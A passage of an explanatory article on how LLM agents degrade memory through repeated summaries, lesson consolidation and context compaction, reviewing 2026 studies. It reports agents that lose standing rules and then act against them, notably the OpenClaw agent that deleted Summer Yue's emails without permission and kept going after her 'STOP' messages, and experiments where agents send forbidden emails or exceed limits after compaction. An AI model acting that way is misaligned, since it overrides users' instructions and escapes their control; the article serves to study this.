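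An agent's rate of drift therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. The default compaction prompt from AWS and Anthropic is a request for whatever is helpful, which is closer to the version without the accuracy instruction.

The audit also criticises such chains, including those of Perez and colleagues, because their agents only paraphrase messages and have no lasting memory. This is a serious flaw for simulating people, but it matters less here because an agent with a rolling summary also has only the text it was given.

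### Chains on 2026 models

Newer models can preserve a text almost perfectly or lose most of it, depending on what the prompt asks for. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through 100 steps of Gemini 3.0 Flash, and repeated this 100 times. The prompt asked the model to share the important parts with the next agent. An average of 8.8 of the 26 facts and other details they tracked survived, or 34%.

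Two-thirds of the details had gone after 20 steps, and the rest were fairly stable, much as in the example with sturdy and fragile details. If every detail had the same chance of surviving each step, ending at 34% after 100 steps would mean that about 81% were still there after 20. The city's name survived in every chain. Sums of money and quantities also survived well, unlike the numbers in Bartlett's chains, whereas percentages, quotations and hedges mostly disappeared within a few steps. At the end, Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to write the message up for a human reader, and it recovered essentially none of the lost details, as the data processing inequality implies.

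They tested the pull directly with ten texts about artificial sweeteners. The texts had the same factual content but ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain, scoring from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, they all scored around 4.4. The gap between the highest and lowest scores had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60, or 12% of the original range, which is the same fraction that λ = 0.9 leaves after 20 steps. If the gap had shrunk by the same proportion at each of the 100 steps, λ would be about 0.98.

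In a third study, the model added lists as well as losing content. The source text set out three perspectives on data privacy, and on average fewer than one remained in the final texts. Those texts contained an average of 1.13 numbered or bulleted structures, though the source had none.

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, got almost the opposite result. Zeng wrote handover notes containing 12 invented facts each and passed them through six relays of DeepSeek-v4-flash, telling it to reissue the complete handover each time. The model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in all five formats tested, from free prose to structured data. It kept 100% when it wrote in ordinary prose with an extra instruction to convey every fact and keep names and numbers verbatim. Most of the small loss in the other formats came at the first step, when the model converted the note into the new format. Asking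 the model to analyse the note before passing it on made little difference.

A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept between 61% and 82%. Its best result equals keeping about 97% at each step, as in the worked example above. Structured data with a fixed set of fields lost more than prose at the first step but changed less after that.

Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. When Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one partway through the small model's chains, the wrong name was still there three relays later in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. The correct name survived at a similar rate in the chains that Zeng did not alter.

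The two experiments differ in models, length and material, but the instruction probably explains much of the gap. Zeng makes a similar point about work by Ao and colleagues, in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. Those stages transformed the content, whereas Zeng's relays only had to pass it on. Compaction is a rather extreme transformation. A model that turns 180,000 tokens into 3,500 can't repeat everything, so its first summary is likely to lose a great deal. The model could copy that short summary almost perfectly, but each later rewrite also has to fit new events into about the same space, so something must be dropped.

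Better models may also fail in a different way. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports on models that edited documents repeatedly. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage done by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% of the damage done by Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. Most of the rest of the Claude models' damage was content they had altered wrongly. These figures are shares of each model's damage, so they don't show that the stronger models altered more text overall. But they suggest that counting lost details will miss most of the damage a strong model does.

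### Measuring drift

The most convenient measure compares the meaning of the whole memory with that of the raw record. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, a conceptual paper without experiments, define drift as

δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

M is the current memory and K is the true content, in practice the raw record. E is an embedding, a list of numbers of the kind that persistent stores use for search, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In the paper's example, a liking for mildly spicy food becomes a liking for spicy food and then a love of very spicy food.

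Lam and colleagues expect drift in an agent without safeguards to grow roughly in proportion to the number of rewrites. They measure drift by cosine distance, which has a maximum of 2, so this growth must eventually stop. The chains that Ghafouri and Ferrara ran levelled off, as one would expect if the text was approaching an attractor.

Embedding distance takes little compute, but it mostly reflects the topic. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's news article, similarity to the original was still about 0.78 after two-thirds of the tracked details had been lost. Embedding distance is also poor at detecting a dropped "not", because a sentence and its negation share nearly all their words and often have similar embeddings.

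An evaluator can instead list the facts in the original and check whether each one survives. Searching for the exact words is simple, but it counts harmless rewording as loss. For one format in Zeng's experiment, the search put the strong model's accuracy about 8 points below its score on questions. With the small model, the search sometimes overstated accuracy, probably because names and numbers had survived while the relations between them had changed. For example, the search would count the $50,000 in the story about the lorry as preserved.

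Question answering avoids this problem by having a separate model read only the rewritten text and answer questions about the original facts. Zeng used fictional facts so that the grader could not answer from general knowledge. But the test covers only what somebody thought to ask about, so it can miss details that were invented in the rewrite. FActScore instead checks the claims in the new text against the original. It catches inventions but not omissions, so a memory reduced to one true sentence could get a perfect score.

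Suppose the original note is "Dana must not email the supplier before 14 March. Sam approves the budget." The measures would probably treat four possible changes like this:

| Change in the rewritten note | Embedding distance | Search for names and dates | Question answering | Checking claims against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" disappears | Small | Misses it | Catches it, if a question covers it | Catches it |
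| The sentence about Sam disappears | Larger | Catches it | Catches it, if a question covers it | Misses it |
| The model adds "because the contract is unsigned" | Fairly small | Misses it | Usually misses it | Catches it |
| "14 March" becomes "14/3" | Small | Reports a false loss | Accepts it | Accepts it |

The missing "not" is the most dangerous change, but it may barely alter the embedding, while losing the routine sentence about Sam alters it more. Asking questions about the original and checking the new claims against it would together catch most of these errors. Both checks need the raw record, though, so once Claude Code has deleted an old session transcript, nobody can measure how far the notes from that session have drifted.

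## How distilling lessons from experience can make an agent worse

A note about Dana's deadline is a statement of fact, so checking it requires the record of what Dana said. Many agents also store lessons, such as "open the cabinet before you put anything in it". Anyone can test a lesson without the record by comparing how many tasks the agent completes with and without the lesson.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran many such tests in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. The lessons usually helped at first but helped less as the agent kept rewriting them. In several cases, the agent ended up doing worse than with no memory.

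### From a solved problem to a stored lesson

In these experiments, each agent repeats the same cycle. It attempts a task, then a model reads the log of the attempt, called a trajectory, and writes down what seems worth remembering. The model merges this new lesson into the store that the agent reads before its next task. Many published systems consolidate their lessons this way after every task, so each new set of lessons is a rewrite of the last.

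Zhang and colleagues built a test called ARC-AGI Stream to see where the loop goes wrong. Its puzzles resemble those in ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning benchmark. The solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and writes a short program that applies the rule to new grids. Each puzzle combines one of six ways to select objects, such as the largest or those inside a frame, with one of seven ways to change them, such as recolouring or mirroring. Puzzles that select objects in the same way form a family. The researchers know each puzzle's family, so they can tell when a lesson mixes two families. They can also supply correct solutions to rule out faulty experience as the cause of a bad lesson.

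At each merge, the model is prompted to write a complete new list of lessons. It can keep an old lesson word for word by giving its number, combine several lessons, or write new ones. Any lesson it doesn't list is lost. In one update reproduced in the appendix, the store contained a single lesson, about puzzles that join two grids side by side. The model read two solved puzzles about objects inside a frame, wrote two lessons about frames and left out the old one, so the agent no longer had a lesson about joined grids.

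### Nineteen puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve

For their best-known result, Zhang and colleagues took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had it write lessons from the correct solutions. It did this either in one pass, reading all the solutions together, or in a stream, updating its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 still solved at least 18 of the 19 puzzles with the one-pass lessons, but only 10 with the streamed ones.

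The paper is inconsistent about this result. According to the abstract of the latest version, GPT-5.4 fails on 54% of the puzzles, but according to the main text, it still solves 54% and fails 46%. The chart shows 52.6% solved, or 10 out of 19, so the abstract seems to have reported the success rate as the failure rate. Zhang, the first author, repeats both claims in a web summary, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*.

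The effect was smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. One-pass lessons averaged 70.0% and streamed lessons 55.8%. The 14-point gap is about twice the typical variation between runs, so streaming seems to be worse. But the 100% starting point exaggerates the damage, because the researchers had picked puzzles that GPT-5.4 got right, and a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time even without lessons.

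A fairer starting point is a set of 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs. It averaged 58.5% on these without memory. With streamed lessons, it averaged 55.1% after one round and 38.5% after ten. The no-memory average may still be a little high because the same runs were used to select the puzzles, but this doesn't affect the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%.

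Part of the damage came earlier than the averages show. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved each of the 33 puzzles at least once in ten runs. After one round of lessons, it failed 11 of them in every run. Its average had barely moved, so it must have been solving the other 22 more reliably, about 83% of the time. The early lessons seem to have made it more reliable on the puzzles they fitted while preventing it from solving others. After ten rounds, it failed 13 puzzles in every run, and its success rate on the remaining 20 had fallen to about 64%.

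### Early gains and later losses

The pattern also appeared in other tests. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then fell until the 100th, in some cases below the score without memory. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a method called Agent Workflow Memory had a success rate of 0.64 after learning from 8 examples and 0.20 after 128, the same as without memory.

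Zhang and colleagues then let four stronger models freely inspect, revise and delete their own memory. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of puzzles without memory, peaked at 80%, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, still above its no-memory score, although according to the table's caption every model finished at or below that level. GLM 5.2 rose from 22% to 44% and fell back to 22%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and fell to 18%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

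These scores come from 50 puzzles, so GPT-5.5's net loss was five puzzles. A fall from the peak is also a weak measure of harm, because the highest of several noisy scores will usually be above the last one even if nothing has changed. This also applies to the paper's comparison of seven published memory systems, all of which fell from their peak in at least one setting. Some of those falls were under one point, but others were too large to dismiss.

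Prompt length doesn't explain the decline. Padding the prompt with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than 4 points.

### Which part of the update does the damage

A streamed update could do harm if the model loses details when it first writes a lesson, lets old lessons influence how it writes the next one, or damages old lessons by editing them. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same solved puzzles in the same order, one at a time, and restricted what it could see or change. After 400 updates, they tested it on 50 new puzzles from the same families.

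| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons (the default) | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the solved examples and write no lessons | 76.6% |

With no memory, GPT-5.4 scored 38.6%, so even the default lessons were slightly better than nothing on this test.

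Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewriting in place is the most damaging single step, but the table doesn't quite support this. Forbidding edits raised the score by 6.8 points, about as much as the default score varied from run to run. Hiding the old lessons raised it by another 20 points, and allowing deletion raised it by 14. Rewriting may well do harm, but old lessons that the model can see and can't remove appear to do at least as much.

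The gain from hiding old lessons fits the prediction, drawn from Kay's experiment, that an agent would do better if it couldn't see its old summary. But the gain appeared only when the model updated after every puzzle. With eight puzzles per update, hiding the old lessons did not help and may have hurt slightly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that old lessons bias the model but also help it place new material, and that the bias builds up more over 400 updates than over 50. A model that can't see its earlier lessons also repeats them. In the runs with eight puzzles per update, its store grew to almost five times as many entries and eventually became too large for the context window.

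The researchers attribute the last gap, between 70.0% and 76.6%, to detail that the model loses when it first writes a lesson. But the examples that produced the 76.6% score included working code. With examples in ordinary language, which is how the model writes its lessons, the score was 70.4%, so the gap may instead come from having the code.

Fewer, larger updates also helped. When the model received 32 solved puzzles at a time, the default version finished at 59.0% instead of 43.2%. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, lessons written in one pass led to scores 17 to 38 points higher than streamed lessons did. Lessons also worked better when the model consolidated each type of chore separately.

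### Keeping the episodes

If consolidation loses useful evidence, an agent should do better by keeping its past episodes. Zhang and colleagues let agents choose whether to keep each solved puzzle as it was, delete it or turn it into a lesson. The agents quickly filled the space for solved puzzles and wrote few lessons. Over 400 steps, they generally solved more puzzles than agents that had to consolidate every time and could not keep any solved puzzles. Agents that could only keep or delete solved puzzles did as well as those that could also write lessons. When the solver could read only the lessons, it did no better than it did without memory.

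According to the abstract, agents with a choice were twice as accurate as those without one, but the ten-run repeats in the appendix support this less clearly. With one puzzle per update, agents with a choice finished at 49.0% and those without at 43.2%. With eight puzzles per update, agents with a choice did worse, finishing at 39.8% against 47.8%. The benefit of having solved examples to read is much better supported, since the 76.6% with them and the 38.6% with no memory are both averages over ten runs.

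On established benchmarks, a log of past attempts was hard to beat. GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of ALFWorld tasks without memory, 90% with the whole log, and between 58% and 85% with the four lesson-writing methods tested. However, the log included a summary of each attempt, which a model had written once and never merged with the others. The results are therefore stronger evidence for summarising each attempt once, rather than repeatedly merging the summaries, than for keeping an unedited record.

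### What goes wrong in the lessons

Some lessons mix rules from different kinds of puzzle. In one run where GPT-5.4 had to consolidate every puzzle, it wrote a lesson about keeping the objects inside a frame and deleting everything else, then added instructions to find an object of the same shape outside the frame and use its colour to mark the centre of the one inside. Keeping framed objects, matching shapes and adding a marker belong to three different puzzle families, and no family in the test combined all three. The model could tell the families apart, because agents that could choose what to keep eventually had examples of all six. But that took them 568 examples, and an agent that must write a lesson at every step has to start writing before it has seen that many.

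Merging can also leave a single lesson to cover everything. After ten rounds through a set of 19 puzzles, one store contained only a procedure for finding the frame, deleting what is outside it and hollowing out what is inside. GPT-5.4 then had to solve a puzzle whose rule was to erase everything of one colour. It wrote a short program that worked on all ten test grids when it had no memory, but when it had the lesson, it searched for a frame, applied the procedure and failed on all ten.

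Other lessons lose the conditions under which they apply. According to one ScienceWorld entry, the agent may need a heat source, such as a lighter or an oven, whenever its task is to change a substance's state. This is good advice for boiling water, but the entry also covers freezing it, which heat would prevent. In a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, an agent that consolidated lessons from all its tasks so far finished 203 points behind one that used only lessons from the current task. The first agent also had about five times as many entries that a model judge labelled overgeneralised, and about 20 times as many that it labelled useless.

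The ALFWorld lessons also got worse as they were rewritten. GPT-5.4 wrote ten general insights, and the much weaker GPT-5-nano then rewrote them 200 times. By the end, 21 of the 38 lessons opened with advice to light up every target with the desk lamp, which matters in only 8 of the 48 test tasks. The largest of the three models that used the lessons completed 41 tasks with the original set, 22 with the final set and 19 with no memory. The weak rewriter probably made the decline worse.

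A lesson can also keep a high rating after its content has changed. In a system called ExpeL, lessons gain votes when the model agrees with them or edits them. The top lesson began as specific advice about examining one object with another, such as a vase with a lamp. After 200 updates it had 99 votes, most of them for earlier versions, and it advised the agent to "prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which any agent would do anyway.

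Zhang and colleagues tested whether one such entry was harmful by removing it. The entry, a lesson from WebShop, was an instruction to go to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, with no definition of "suitable" and no stopping point. Removing it raised GPT-5.4-mini's successful purchases from 7 to 14 out of 50 and cut its clicks on "next page" from 421 to 181. GPT-5-mini improved from 18 to 23. These were single runs, but the drop in clicks makes it fairly clear that the lesson did harm by keeping the agent paging through results.

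Lessons can also fit past examples too closely. Agents that saw puzzles from only one family kept solving exact repeats but failed on simple variations. In ALFWorld, one overfitted lesson was to put a mug in the cabinet once it was hot, although the task may be to put a heated object on a countertop or a shelf. That lesson came from a run with all six types of chore, so a lack of task variety isn't the only cause of overfitting.

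Repetition can also make a lesson vaguer. GPT-5-mini rewrote a lesson 50 times while being given the same puzzle, whose rule was to recolour the largest object. The first version mentioned "max size". The fiftieth referred instead to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", so a solver could no longer tell what to measure. This looks more like the loss of a condition than overfitting, which is how Zhang describes it.

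The harm a bad lesson does depends on whether the agent follows it. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic tool to improve the solver's prompt, and the new prompt told the solver to treat any stored strategy "only as a tentative hint". Accuracy with a badly degraded store rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. Agents may also ignore good lessons. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) describes experiments that altered stored experience to see whether behaviour changed, and agents often failed to make real use of condensed lessons. An agent may therefore do well with a memory store without having learned from the lessons in it.

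### Gist and exact detail

Psychologists use the word "schema" for a general pattern that people build from many experiences. The participants who turned Bartlett's canoes into boats were fitting the story to schemas they already had. According to one influential theory, complementary learning systems, the brain stores individual episodes quickly in one system and extracts schemas slowly in another, so that learning something new doesn't overwrite what is already there. Zhang and colleagues argue that agents should also keep episodes and schemas separate, and that rewriting memory after every task merges them.

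Fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed, makes a related distinction between two traces of an experience that people store in parallel, a verbatim trace of the exact details and a gist trace of the general meaning. The verbatim trace fades faster, so people come to rely on the gist. That is how someone who studied a list containing "bed", "rest" and "awake" can later be sure that "sleep" was on it.

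One series of lessons about frames changed in a similar way. The original explained how to find the frame and delete everything outside it, and gave a formula for mirroring the objects inside. A later version replaced the formula with a step for recolouring the objects, and the last version replaced that step with one for moving them. Each time, the model kept the general procedure almost word for word but replaced the specific step.

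In the theory, people form both the verbatim trace and the gist directly from the event. Under streamed consolidation in ARC-AGI Stream, by contrast, the model writes a lesson from a solved example that it then no longer has, and later writes new lessons from old ones. Each rewrite pulls the lesson towards what the model expects a lesson to be like, so the gist itself can become false. Someone who wrongly recalls "sleep" still has the topic of the list right, but the lesson that mixed three families describes a kind of puzzle that didn't exist.

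### Context collapse

Sometimes an agent loses nearly all its stored advice in a single rewrite. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call this context collapse. They saw it while testing Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model rewrites all its accumulated advice at every step. The test used AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. At step 60 the advice was 18,282 tokens long, and accuracy was 66.7%. At step 61 the model cut the advice to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without any accumulated advice.

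This was a single case study, but the ALFWorld experiments produced another example. In one update, GPT-5-nano merged 50 lessons, totalling about 48,500 characters, into a single lesson of fewer than 2,000. The largest model that used the lessons completed 37 of 48 tasks before the merge and 24 after it, still more than the 19 it completed without memory.

Losses like these would be unlikely if each detail had a constant chance of surviving each rewrite. A store can look healthy for 60 rewrites and be nearly empty after the next, so the average loss per rewrite is a poor guide to the risk of a sudden one.

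The 2025 paper's remedy, ACE, keeps advice as separate items, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or harmed. The model proposes small additions and ordinary software merges them, so the model never has to rewrite everything at once. ACE beat the other methods in the paper by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks. But it didn't stop the slower decline. In the later comparison of seven memory systems, ACE's score on AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini ended 50 points below its peak, the largest fall of any system there.

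### The case for consolidation

Zhang and colleagues accept that raw histories won't work in the long term, because they grow without limit and are hard to apply to new combinations of problems. Inhar (2026), in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, also treats compression as unavoidable and argues for limiting how much behaviour each update can affect. If the same requests keep retrieving the same parts of memory, the expected change in behaviour depends on how likely a request is to retrieve a part that has just changed. For example, if 2% of requests retrieve a certain lesson, rewriting it should affect only about 2% of what the agent does, whereas rewriting a document that the agent reads every time can affect everything it does.

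Lessons also beat logs in a few of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons. On 100 AppWorld test tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74 with ACE, at most 70 with any version of the log, and 68 without memory.

*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that gains can last. Its system attempts each task eight times and compares the attempts to find which decisions changed the outcome. It then writes a lesson, including when the lesson applies, checks it against similar lessons in the store, and adds or deletes entries. It never edits an entry, so each lesson keeps its exact wording until the system deletes it.

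With GPT-5.6 Sol, Hippo raised success on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, from 64.2% to 72.9%. Song and colleagues then changed only how the system updated its store. Adding lessons without deleting any gave 70.1%, and repeated rewriting gave 54.6%, well below the score with no memory. The methods ranked in the same order in the ARC-AGI experiment, which used a different model and different tasks, so the case against unrestricted rewriting is considerably stronger. It isn't obvious why editing is so much worse than deleting a lesson and adding its replacement, since both involve new text. Perhaps the model leaves more of the store alone when it can't edit.

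After 400 coding tasks, Hippo was still ahead. The agent using it solved 86% of the first 50 tasks and 82% of 50 unseen ones. Two rival systems had improved at first and then dropped below their no-memory scores. One of them, ReasoningBank, only adds lessons without merging them, and by then it had 665 entries to Hippo's 83. Hippo also beat its own add-only version by 14 points on the early tasks and 16 on the unseen ones. So an agent that never rewrites its lessons can still get worse, perhaps because misleading entries stay in the store and useful ones become harder to find.

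This long test used one model and one order of tasks, and eight attempts per task take much more compute than one. Song and colleagues point out that extra attempts help even without memory. On four of the WebArena sites, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 64.3% of single attempts, but at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 73.6% of tasks. An agent would have to know which attempt had succeeded to benefit from this.

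*Memory as Belief* (2026) also reports gains from a system that learns to estimate how useful each memory will be. These gains generally grew as the agent worked through more tasks, though differences in difficulty between stages may explain some of the trend. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes keeping the recorded history unchanged while letting the agent revise its lessons, so that the agent can reconsider an earlier conclusion.

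Better consolidation can't make up for bad experience. Zhang and colleagues supplied correct solutions in their clearest tests, but a working agent also learns from its failures. In one of their runs, GPT-5.4 turned a recurring bug into a lesson. *Memory Contagion* (2026) reports that biased experiences affected an agent's later behaviour even with perfect consolidation, and even when only 20% of its memories were biased. One bias it tested, labelled "authority", had no effect in 15 later runs, so it is uncertain how widely this holds.

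## How summaries drop standing instructions

When an agent loses a useful lesson, its score usually falls, so a test can reveal the loss. Losing a rule may not affect the score. Suppose Dana tells the project assistant never to email a supplier without her approval, and a later summary leaves out the rule. The assistant can still plan the review and finish the project on time, perhaps sooner than with the rule.

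In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a standing instruction a side constraint. It governs how an agent carries out a task and applies until the user withdraws it or there is nothing left for it to apply to. A model that compacts a conversation tries to record what the agent needs to continue, mainly the goal, progress and next steps. It can easily leave out a side constraint because the agent can continue without it.

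People often state their rules at the start, so hours of work may separate a rule from the first compaction. Wang and colleagues placed the same rule at different points in long histories, and summaries usually kept it more often when it came near the end. In histories of agents using tools, the best summaries kept about 90% of rules at 10,000 tokens. That share fell as the history grew to 100,000 tokens, while the summaries stayed about the same length.

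Summaries can also drop a rule because it is rarely the current step. Ying, Wu and colleagues point out in *The Missing Boundary* (2026) that people and models describe progress in positive terms, as what has been done and what comes next. A prohibition concerns something that hasn't happened, so a summary can omit it and still read well.

Finally, the rule may not be recorded anywhere outside the conversation. A coding agent that loses a user's request for a search box can work it out from the half-built search box in the project files, but those files won't show that the user also told it to leave the payments code alone.

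The methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept an average of 17% of rules after one compaction. GPT-5.4-mini kept anywhere from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the prompt and the material. Some of the histories were artificial, made by joining about 128 separate chats, and a model might reasonably treat a rule from the first chat as no longer applying. But retention was also low in unbroken research sessions, and no method kept more than 28.6% of the rules that already appeared in real software requests. Calling a rule important helped only somewhat, raising retention from 9% to 22% with one model and prompt.

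### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, she asked the agent to check the inbox and propose emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The instruction had worked on what she called her toy inbox, but her real one was far larger and triggered compaction.

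The agent then started deleting emails in bulk. A screenshot shows Yue writing "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within about two minutes, while the agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. When somebody asked whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails or had made a rookie mistake, she called it a "rookie mistake".

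The explanation is Yue's own: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes it to her. It is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she sent new messages. Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, whereas *Incident 1542* says only that it reportedly tried to.

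Wang and colleagues re-created the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave the agent an inbox and a similar instruction, compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens, and then sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete anything. The agent never deleted an email before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but did so afterwards in 30 of them.

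The rule survived in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it survived (8%). The sessions came from 20 random seeds with five follow-up messages each, so they are not fully independent, but the difference is large.

When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session they reproduce, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. Compaction had changed the goal as well as dropping the rule, so the repeated rule conflicted with the summary, which may explain why the agent still deleted emails.

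### What agents do once the rule is gone

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured the effect in seven models from different developers, using nine scenarios. Each scenario begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then does routine work, the software compacts the history, and a user asks for what the rule forbids. A program checks the agent's action, for example by reading the address on the email, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

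No model broke a rule when it could see the full history, but after one compaction the models broke rules in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 4% for Gemini-3.5-flash and zero for GLM-5.1. When Chen left the rule out entirely, the agents took the action the rule would have forbidden in 47% of runs, so on average compaction undid much, but not all, of the rule's effect.

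Chen also argues that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek's violation rate was 59% after compaction and 37% with no rule. But each rate comes from only 27 runs, so the difference is 16 violations against 10, which could easily be chance.

Violations depended on whether the rule was still in the summary. In five of the models, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where it stayed in the summary and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. Some of those runs included text that Chen planted to crowd out the rule or get the summariser to omit it. A smaller test with GLM-5.1 had no planted text and had the same result. The model broke no rules when it could see a long, uncompacted history. It broke them in 60% of runs when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

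To find out which model was responsible, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule in 15 runs of each pair.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main experiment, largely because it wrote summaries that kept the rule. When it worked from another model's summary, it broke the rule about half the time. The agent also matters. When both models worked from DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule nearly three times as often as Claude did, so Chen goes too far in concluding that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent. The software around the model also has an effect, and GLM's violation rate rose to 70% with the summarising component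 of LangMem, a widely available memory library.

Five of the scenarios used rules that an organisation might invent, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English. Compaction raised violations of these rules by 50 percentage points. The other four used norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, and violations of those rose by only 6 points. A model that learned such a norm in training can follow it without a reminder, but training couldn't have taught it one company's spending limit. The smaller rise therefore doesn't mean that summaries preserve these norms better.

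When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four compactions.

### Benchmarks that hardly register the loss

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that some agents that compact often still do well on long tasks, which suggests that compaction is not this damaging in general. They tested four models on three kinds of work that can take hours: reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding existing programs from scratch, and training small language models. They forced compaction at points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, so some agents compacted once or twice and others more than 20 times.

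The scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored about 0.60 on reproducing papers when it compacted late and 0.38 when it compacted early. The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rarely compacted, so its results provide little evidence either way.

The other methods also failed to beat the standard one, in which the agent summarises its own work. One alternative saved the complete history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. When reproducing papers, the two models with large windows scored about the same as before, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent may not open such a file. The comparison also measured only scores, so it doesn't show whether a saved history would help an agent keep to its rules.

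The same runs lost many rules. The program-building task has three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth, even though the summary prompt explicitly called for constraints that should persist.

Some of that rise probably comes from the mix of models, because the models that compacted most often also dropped the most rules. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, and GPT-5.4 left out 1.76. Claude Opus 4.6 left out only 0.51 and never lost all three, so a model can keep most of its rules under an ordinary prompt.

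Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 specific instructions before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them, far more than in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, who mostly tested smaller open models. But the losses were very uneven:

| Type of instruction | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to go about the work | 35.9% |
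| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

When a second model judged the same summaries, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, but instructions about what to build still survived best. Salle and colleagues argue that the problem doesn't show up in benchmarks because they set a fixed goal and let the agent keep its work on disk. After a compaction, the agent can reread its files and recover nearly everything that affects its score.

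### When a missing rule does harm

In Chen's experiment, agents that lost a rule broke it more than a third of the time. Salle and colleagues looked for the same effect and found only weak evidence of it. They took 60 program-building runs in which the agent had not broken a rule before the first compaction, and checked each rule after each summary. Agents broke a rule missing from the summary before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases, and a surviving rule in 0.3%. In the real coding sessions, agents broke 29% of the missing instructions that became relevant again and 19% of the surviving ones, but both differences could be due to chance.

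The two papers are compatible because they measure different things. The chance that compaction leads to a violation is roughly

P(rule lost) × P(forbidden action comes up) × P(agent takes it)

In Chen's scenarios the middle term is 1, since every run ends with a request for the forbidden action. In ordinary work it can be close to zero. An agent that is already writing its own program has little reason to copy the original, and agents in those 60 runs never broke the rules on copying and originality after a compaction, although summaries had dropped those rules more than 2,600 times. Half of the instructions that went missing from the real sessions never became relevant again.

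Ying and colleagues at Tencent tested this by putting five models through simulated office and technical jobs. They separately varied whether the agent could see its limits and whether a forbidden action was available. Nobody tried to trick the agents, and they could always finish the job in a permitted way.

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits visible | 0% | 9% |
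| Limits missing | 0% | 55% |

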